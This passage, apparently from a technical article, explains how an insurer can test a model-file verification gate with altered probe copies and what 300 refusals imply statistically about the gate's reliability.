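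Regular refusals of probes will clutter the security logs, and someone will want to hide them. If the insurer suppresses alerts for anything labelled "probe", an intruder can put that label on a malicious model. The insurer can more safely suppress alerts only for the probes' exact digests, and only when the gate has refused them. The gate itself must have no special rule for probes, or they would test only that rule.

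### What 300 refusals show

The altered-byte test changes only one byte, so it would probably miss a verifier bug that skips part of a large file. The insurer can instead submit 300 copies of the model, each with one randomly chosen byte altered.

Suppose the gate refuses all 300. If it wrongly admitted a share p of such copies, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A gate that admitted more than 1% of the copies would refuse all 300 less than 5% of the time, which makes 1% the approximate 95% upper bound on the share it admits. With n trials and no wrong admissions, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, so the insurer would need about 3,000 trials to lower it to 0.1%.

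In this example, the bound means that the verifier probably covers at least 99% of the bytes, provided the trials are independent. A gate normally gives the same answer to the same file, so submitting one altered copy 300 times is little better than submitting it once.

The result also applies only to the kind of fault that the insurer drew at random. Suppose the insurer had used GitHub's faulty tool and submitted 300 different models without any attestation. The tool would have rejected them all, and the insurer would have calculated an upper bound of 1% for missing evidence. But the same gate could have admitted every model that had a fairness result but no provenance. Dividing the 300 trials among 12 kinds of fault would cover more faults, but with 25 trials each, the bound for any one kind would rise to about 11%.

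An attacker who knows which part of the file the verifier skips can make the change there, rather than at random, and succeed every time. An attacker who has to guess can keep trying. At an admission rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The insurer should limit repeated submissions from one account and investigate a series of refusals, even though the gate worked each time.

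If the gate admits one of the 300, the insurer should look for the bug rather than calculate a new bound. It should draw 300 new copies after fixing the bug, because the fix may work only for the byte that exposed it. It should also run new trials after upgrading the verifier, since an upgrade can remove a check, as version 2.0.0 of sigstore-java did.
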